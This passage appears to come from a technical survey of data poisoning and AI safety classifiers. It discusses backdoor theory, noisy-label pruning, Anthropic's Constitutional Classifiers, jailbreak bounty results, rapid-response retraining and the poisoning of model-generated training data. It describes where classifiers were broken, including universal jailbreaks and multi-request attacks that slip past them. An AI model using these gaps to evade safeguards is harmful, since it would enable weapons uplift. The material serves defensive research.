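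None of these experiments used image classifiers. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) presents a theory that covers classifiers, based on a single artificial neuron and idealised data. It predicts how strong a planted pattern must be when the attacker controls a share π of the data. If the model works with fixed features, the required strength is proportional to π^(−1/2), so an attacker with a hundredth of the poison needs a pattern ten times as strong. If the model learns its own features, as modern networks do, the required strength is proportional to π^(−1/4), so the same attacker needs a pattern only about three times as strong. Small image experiments showed a difference in the same direction. In this theory, the attacker's share matters so weakly that a large clean collection protects much less than one might expect.

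If a fixed number of examples is enough to poison a single model, partition voting becomes more attractive as collections grow. With 50 parts of 1,000 pictures each, half of the CIFAR-10 test pictures were safe against nine changes to the training set. A collection a hundred times as large would allow 5,000 parts of the same size. If the models split their votes in the same proportions, the vote would tolerate about 900 changes, while an undefended network might still be poisoned by the same few hundred pictures. Accuracy would not improve much, though, because each model would still learn from only 1,000 pictures.

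### Choosing data by where networks disagree

Partition voting uses all the data, but developers of large models often want to train on less to save computing. They usually keep the examples that are hardest for a network, since it should learn the most from them. Like the similar rule in the last section, this rule tends to select mislabelled pictures. Horváth, Sintorn and Singh (2026), in *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination*, changed 10 per cent of CIFAR-10's labels at random and kept the quarter of the pictures that ranked hardest on a common measure. Training on that quarter gave 27.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 81.8 per cent for a quarter chosen at random.

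Their alternative needs no verified set. They briefly train three networks from different random starts and, for each network, rank all the examples from easiest (near 0) to hardest (1). A mislabelled picture is usually hard for all three, while a correctly labelled picture near the border between two classes, which is worth keeping, may be easy for one network and hard for another.

Each example can be scored by the variance of its three ranks or by its total rank variance, m(1 − m), where m is the average rank. Total rank variance is highest for examples of medium difficulty.

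| Example | Three ranks | Variance | Total rank variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled | 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.02 |
| Correct, near a border | 0.30, 0.60, 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Mislabelled, but one network finds it fairly easy | 0.35, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.19 |

Horváth and colleagues use total rank variance to decide which data to keep because plain variance can rank a mislabelled picture above a correct one, as the last row shows. Plain variance works better for deciding how often to show each example during training, because it gives mislabelled examples less weight on average.

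Selecting a quarter of the data by total rank variance beat selecting it at random by 3.8 to 11.3 percentage points in every test with corrupted labels on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Training the three extra networks added only 2 to 4 per cent to the computation. Using plain variance instead to choose how often to show each example raised accuracy by 2.6 to 9.6 points with corrupted labels and lowered it by 1.2 points on clean data.

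The mathematical guarantee is much narrower than these results suggest. It requires that less than half of the labels be wrong and that wrong labels mostly cause larger losses than right ones. In the formal definition, a randomly chosen mislabelled example must have a larger loss than a randomly chosen correct one at least three times out of four. The strongest theorem, which separates most of the mislabelled examples from the useful ones, also has an error term of

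√( log(2N/δ) / (2K) )

where N is the number of examples, K the number of networks and δ the permitted chance of failure. For 50,000 pictures, three networks and δ = 0.05, this is about 1.6. The variance of ranks between 0 and 1 can never exceed 0.25, so the theorem says nothing about the three-network version that Horváth and colleagues actually use. It would need at least 465 networks to say anything.

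A weaker result holds for any number of networks. If the defender keeps a quarter of the data, and the probability that a mislabelled example scores higher than a correct one is at most 0.1875, the kept examples are no more corrupted than a random selection would be on average. They can still include many corrupted examples. In one test, 7 to 9 per cent of the examples selected by the rank scores were mislabelled. A quarter of CIFAR-10 is 12,500 pictures, and 7 per cent of those is 875.

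The guarantee also covers only wrong labels, so it excludes altered pictures and clean-label poisoning. It doesn't cover some backdoors with wrong labels either. In the earlier example of trucks marked with yellow squares and labelled "bird", those pictures will not be especially hard for a network that quickly learns the square. They may then rank near the middle, where total rank variance is highest, and the defender would keep them over ordinary trucks.

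## Safety classifiers for language models: written rules and generated labels

The defences against poisoning in the last four sections all start from labelled examples. A company that wants to stop its chatbot from helping someone make a chemical weapon has few real examples to collect, and only specialists could label them. It also doesn't know who will ask, or how they will disguise the request.

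*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude chatbots, built classifiers meant to stop *jailbreaks*, which are inputs designed to make a chatbot give answers that its safety training should make it refuse. Anthropic's developers write rules that define which content is harmful and which is acceptable. A language model uses those rules to generate labelled examples, and classifiers trained on the examples screen the chatbot's inputs and outputs.

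### From rules to classifiers

The rules consist of a list of harmful topics and a list of harmless ones. In the version for chemical weapons, the harmful list covers obtaining, producing and delivering the most strictly controlled chemicals. The harmless list includes school chemistry, cooking and cleaning products. It also includes crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as phishing and forging an identity card, because this classifier isn't meant to detect them.

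The developers then take these steps:

1. Ask a language model that has no safety training to write requests on the listed topics, along with harmful and harmless answers.
2. Use another language model to remove any refusals that the first one wrote by mistake.
3. Translate and paraphrase the examples, and rewrite some in the style of known jailbreaks.
4. Add ordinary harmless requests collected from contractors.
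5. Train one language model to classify inputs and another to classify outputs.
6. Choose the blocking thresholds that catch the most attacks without exceeding fixed limits on wrongly blocked requests.

The harmless list helped the classifier catch attacks as well as avoid false alarms. Adding examples from it improved robustness by more than 40 per cent, even though the training data already contained other harmless text. A classifier that can't distinguish a school experiment from weapons production needs a high threshold to avoid flagging the experiment, which lets more attacks through.

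The output classifier has to judge an answer before it is complete, because users see the words as the chatbot produces them. For an answer of T tokens, with label y = 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 otherwise, training minimises

λ · (loss from predicting the next token) + Σ loss(y, pₜ)

where the sum runs over t from 1 to T, and pₜ is the estimated probability, after t tokens, that the whole answer will be harmful. The first term keeps the classifier from losing its general command of language. As training proceeds, Sharma and colleagues gradually replace pₜ with the highest estimate so far. This matches how the classifier works in use, where one estimate above the threshold ends the answer for good.

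In a test on 10,000 attacks, the classifiers blocked 96.7 per cent, but in 1.17 per cent of the attacks they stopped the answer too late, after the harmful part had already appeared.

### Automated tests

The main automated test used 10,000 generated attacks, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web article that shares the paper's title. The classifiers cut the share of attacks that succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. Sharma and colleagues deliberately included attacks that used techniques absent from the training data, much as Kang and colleagues tested image classifiers against unforeseen attacks.

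The researchers had discarded attacks that failed even against a model without safety training, so the 86 per cent is not the success rate of a typical jailbreak. They also chose the thresholds using their own collection of jailbreaks, so the 4.4 per cent may be slightly too low.

The classifiers added 23.7 per cent to the cost of computing. On a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised the share of refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, which was too few to be statistically significant. But these refusals fall mostly on people who ask about chemistry:

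| Harmless questions | Blocked by the classifiers |
|---|---|
| Chemistry questions from ordinary chatbot users | 3.4% |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test | 1.5% |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test | 26% |

Larger classifiers generally made fewer errors on the two chemistry tests. Sharma and colleagues therefore attribute the high error rate on GPQA to the classifier's limited ability in chemistry, and they expect the rate to fall.

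### People trying to break the system

Generated attacks can't show what a determined person would think of, so Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version. It offered up to $15,000 for a *universal* jailbreak, one method that works on the vast majority of questions in a field. Participants tried to get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. About 183 people took an active part over two months, and Sharma and colleagues estimate that they spent 4,720 hours (90 per cent confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

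None of the 113 submitted reports contained answers to all ten questions, even when an answer needed only half the detail that an unguarded model would give. Nine reports contained more than six answers that met this standard. When answers needed full detail, no report contained more than five, and the most successful person got six across all their reports.

This version blocked about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, too much for practical use. Sharma and colleagues also replayed a tenth of the participants' prompts against several systems. About 14 per cent succeeded against a model with only safety training, 2 per cent with an input classifier added and 0.5 per cent with both classifiers. An improved version let through even fewer while blocking about 1.7 per cent of traffic, but the participants had not written their prompts to attack that version.

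A public trial in February 2025 tested a more practical version. Over seven days, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got all eight answers in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and that another had come close.

The participants had two advantages over a real attacker. They learned at once from an automated grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker might have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged throughout the week, although in normal use it could have investigated people who kept triggering them.

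### Whether only universal jailbreaks matter

The programmer Simon Willison criticised the goal of the first contest. He argued that a jailbreak working on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps.

Sharma and colleagues chose the goal with a particular attacker in mind, someone without expert knowledge who needs reliable help at many stages of a long project. They illustrate the reasoning with a simple model. The attacker has to complete every step, and succeeds at a step with probability 0.95 given a fully detailed answer and 0.5 given half the detail. The best participant got full detail on six questions out of ten, so they assume that an attacker facing the classifiers gets full detail 60 per cent of the time and half the detail otherwise. The chance of completing one step is then

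0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

If the project takes 50 steps, the chance of completing it falls from about 8 per cent (0.95⁵⁰) to about two in a million (0.77⁵⁰).

This reduction depends on the attacker never recovering from a mistake, which Sharma and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. If the attacker notices each failed step and can retry it once with the same chance of success, the probability of completing all 50 steps is about 88 per cent without the classifiers and 7 per cent with them. That is still a large reduction, but by a factor of 13 instead of 36,000. The model also doesn't fit an expert who lacks only one piece of information, for whom a partial jailbreak could be enough.

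### The 2026 successor

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a replacement that takes less compute to run. They made three changes after further testing revealed weaknesses in the original design.

The first change replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an *exchange classifier*, which reads each answer together with the request that led to it, because some answers are impossible to judge without the request. This made the system harder to attack but increased the computation it needed by 50%.

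Putting a smaller classifier in front of the large one reduces the cost. The small classifier checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the large one. Many false alarms are acceptable at this stage because the small classifier can't refuse anything itself. If it costs a third as much to run as the large one and passes on a tenth of the traffic, the pair costs 1/3 + 1/10, or about 43 per cent, of what it would cost to run the large one on everything.

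The third change was to replace the small classifier with a *linear probe*, a simple formula applied to numbers that the chatbot already computes while writing its answer. The probe's estimate after t tokens is

pₜ = σ(W·ψₜ + b)

where ψₜ lists the chatbot's internal values at that point, W and b are learned weights, and σ converts the result into a probability. In Cunningham and colleagues' example, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token and a small separate classifier about 8 billion.

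Training a probe to score individual tokens is difficult because each label applies to a whole exchange. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to discuss weapons. If training gave every token the label of its exchange, the probe would learn to rate the shared paragraph as 50 per cent likely to be harmful. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens to get zₜ, and weight the loss at each token in proportion to exp(zₜ/τ), with τ = 1. A token with a score of 2 then counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −4. The probe can give the harmless paragraph a low score in the harmful exchange with almost no penalty, while a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange incurs a large one.

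When the probe flags an exchange as suspicious, a larger classifier scores it too, and the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The combination works better than either alone because the probe's errors and the classifier's overlap less than those of two separate classifiers.

Paid attackers tested each design. In the table, a serious success is any method that got answers with at least half the normal detail on more than five of eight questions.

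| System | Serious successes | Attempts | Share of real traffic refused | Computing cost (original design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final system clearly uses less computation, but its refusal rate improved less than the paper's headline comparison suggests. Cunningham and colleagues compare its rate of 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent reported in the 2025 paper. In their own test, the older design refused only 0.073 per cent.

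The evidence on robustness is even weaker, because there were so few successes. If each attempt were as likely to succeed against the final system as against the original design, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 successes on average, with about a 12 per cent chance of one or none. The tests also differed in the chatbot they guarded and, in part, in the questions and payments. In an estimated 1,736 hours of attempts, nobody found a method that got the final system to answer all eight questions. Nobody found one in the paid test of the two-stage system either, but experts outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks for it, with considerable effort and automated tools.

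All these results come from Anthropic, which sells access to these chatbots. Cunningham and colleagues mention that British and American government institutes also attacked versions of the system, but don't report what the institutes found.

### Listing harms instead of attackers

Unlike the defences based on game theory, these classifiers don't require an estimate of what each attacker gains from a mistake. The rules concern only the content, so a terrorist, a curious student and a paid tester who ask for the same recipe get the same refusal. Developers also don't have to specify a set of permitted changes, as they would for a worst-case defence, though the rewriting in step 3 depends on the disguises they can imagine. But they get no guarantee like the one that comes from solving a worst-case problem exactly.

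The rules are easy to change. Sharma and colleagues' first system covered a broad range of weapons. To narrow the next one to chemical weapons, they wrote new lists and generated new data. When a classifier blocked too many harmless requests of some kind, they could add that kind to the harmless list and retrain.

But a list protects only against the harms on it. The chemical weapons classifier is deliberately trained on data that teaches it to let requests about phishing through, so only the chatbot's own safety training can stop them. The classifier also lets through requests involving harms that nobody has thought of, though by accident, and nothing stops those if the chatbot's training doesn't cover them either.

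Rules about content also fail when a harmful project consists of requests that are each harmless on their own. Someone planning a crime may need a bus timetable, but a classifier that blocked requests for bus timetables would be useless. Reading the whole conversation helps if all the requests are in it, but not if they are spread over several weeks or accounts. More accurate labels wouldn't help, because "harmless" is the correct label for each request. The developer would have to look for patterns across conversations, and Sharma and colleagues recommend monitoring as one of several additional defences.

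The rules also don't cover attackers who want the classifier to refuse too much. A competitor who tried to make a chatbot useless to chemists would be carrying out an availability attack, but the tests above rewarded only people who obtained harmful answers.

### Retraining after a few observed attacks

If some attacks will always get through, the developer can try to make each one work only briefly. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how much a defender can learn from a single example of a new attack. Their best method has three steps:

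1. Give the observed attack to a language model and ask for attacks in the same style on other harmful subjects. Peng and colleagues requested 1,000 for each type of attack.
2. Retrain the input classifier on these attacks, along with ordinary harmless requests.
3. Adjust the threshold so that the classifier refuses no more of the harmless requests than before.

They tested it against six types of attack on three chatbots. After the defender had seen one example of each type, the success rate of further attacks of the same types fell by an average of 99.6 per cent. The success rate of variants the defender had not seen fell by 93.6 per cent. Most of the benefit came from the generated attacks. Retraining on the observed examples alone left an average success rate of 12 per cent across both tests, compared with 1.3 per cent when the generated attacks were included.

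A simpler method, in which a language model wrote text patterns to search for, did almost as well on repeated attacks but much worse on variants. The chatbots in these tests are old, and the same factors may not hold for newer ones, but the comparison suggests that the defender should retrain a classifier rather than just block the exact attack.

Quick retraining requires the defender to notice the attack. Peng and colleagues assume that the defender can recognise a harmful answer after the chatbot has given it. They also note that the approach suits harms that require long use of a jailbroken chatbot, and may be inadequate if a single answer can do serious damage.

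It also brings back untrusted data, because the examples come from attackers, who might choose them to influence the retraining, just as the merchant in the first section sent junk mail full of a rival's name. Step 3 limits the overall damage to harmless requests, but an attacker could target one narrow subject that rarely appears among the requests used to set the threshold. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know the method may find ways to exploit it, and leave the question to further research.

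### Cheap labels that nobody has fully checked

Experts usually have to examine a file to label it, but a language model can generate text for a topic whose label is already known. A thousand more examples are easy to produce, and outsiders can't add bad ones by sending mail or uploading files.

A generated example's label is correct only if the model wrote what it was asked to write. Sharma and colleagues used automated filters to remove refusals and irrelevant answers from the generated text. They also tried adding attacks and similar but harmless examples from a program that generates jailbreaks. They left this data out for the chemical weapons classifier because many of the supposedly harmless examples were so close to the harmful topics that the labels were unreliable.

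Random mistakes of this kind do limited damage, but a language model may make the same mistake every time. Suppose it writes 100,000 examples, of which 1,000 concern the treatment of people exposed to nerve agents. If it mislabels 2 per cent of these at random, 980 correct examples remain and the classifier will probably learn the right answer. If it instead labels the whole subject harmful, all 1,000 labels are wrong, and generating ten times as much data produces 10,000 wrong labels. A person who read 100 random examples would see about one of these errors.

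Language models have fixed tendencies in what they treat as harmful. Sharma and colleagues found that classifiers built from a safety-trained model did worse than those built from a model without safety training. They suggest that such training can lead a model to treat all discussion of explosives, for example, as harmful, even when the written rules prohibit only some of it.

The tests may not reveal mistakes like these, because language models also graded the answers. Sharma and colleagues found that the grading sometimes failed to distinguish general knowledge from usable instructions. In the public trial, the grader refused to grade about 1 per cent of the submissions, although Anthropic calculates that rerunning it would have changed only 0.26 per cent of the results. If the models that write, filter and grade the text all make the same mistake, their agreement gives little assurance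 that the results are correct.

Generating the training data with a language model does not remove the risk of poisoning. The model that writes the examples was itself trained on web text, which anyone can add to, and a few hundred planted documents may be enough to give it a backdoor. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested eleven defences that filter or rewrite training data. They found that some poison in text written by one language model still affected other models trained on that text, whichever defence was used. They tested general language models, not safety classifiers.

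A developer who finds a mistake in generated data can correct the rule and generate the data again, which a company with millions of old malware labels can't do. But harmful answers that the classifier wrongly allows are harder to discover than wrong refusals, because a chemist whose question is refused may complain, while someone who gets a harmful answer has good reason not to report it.
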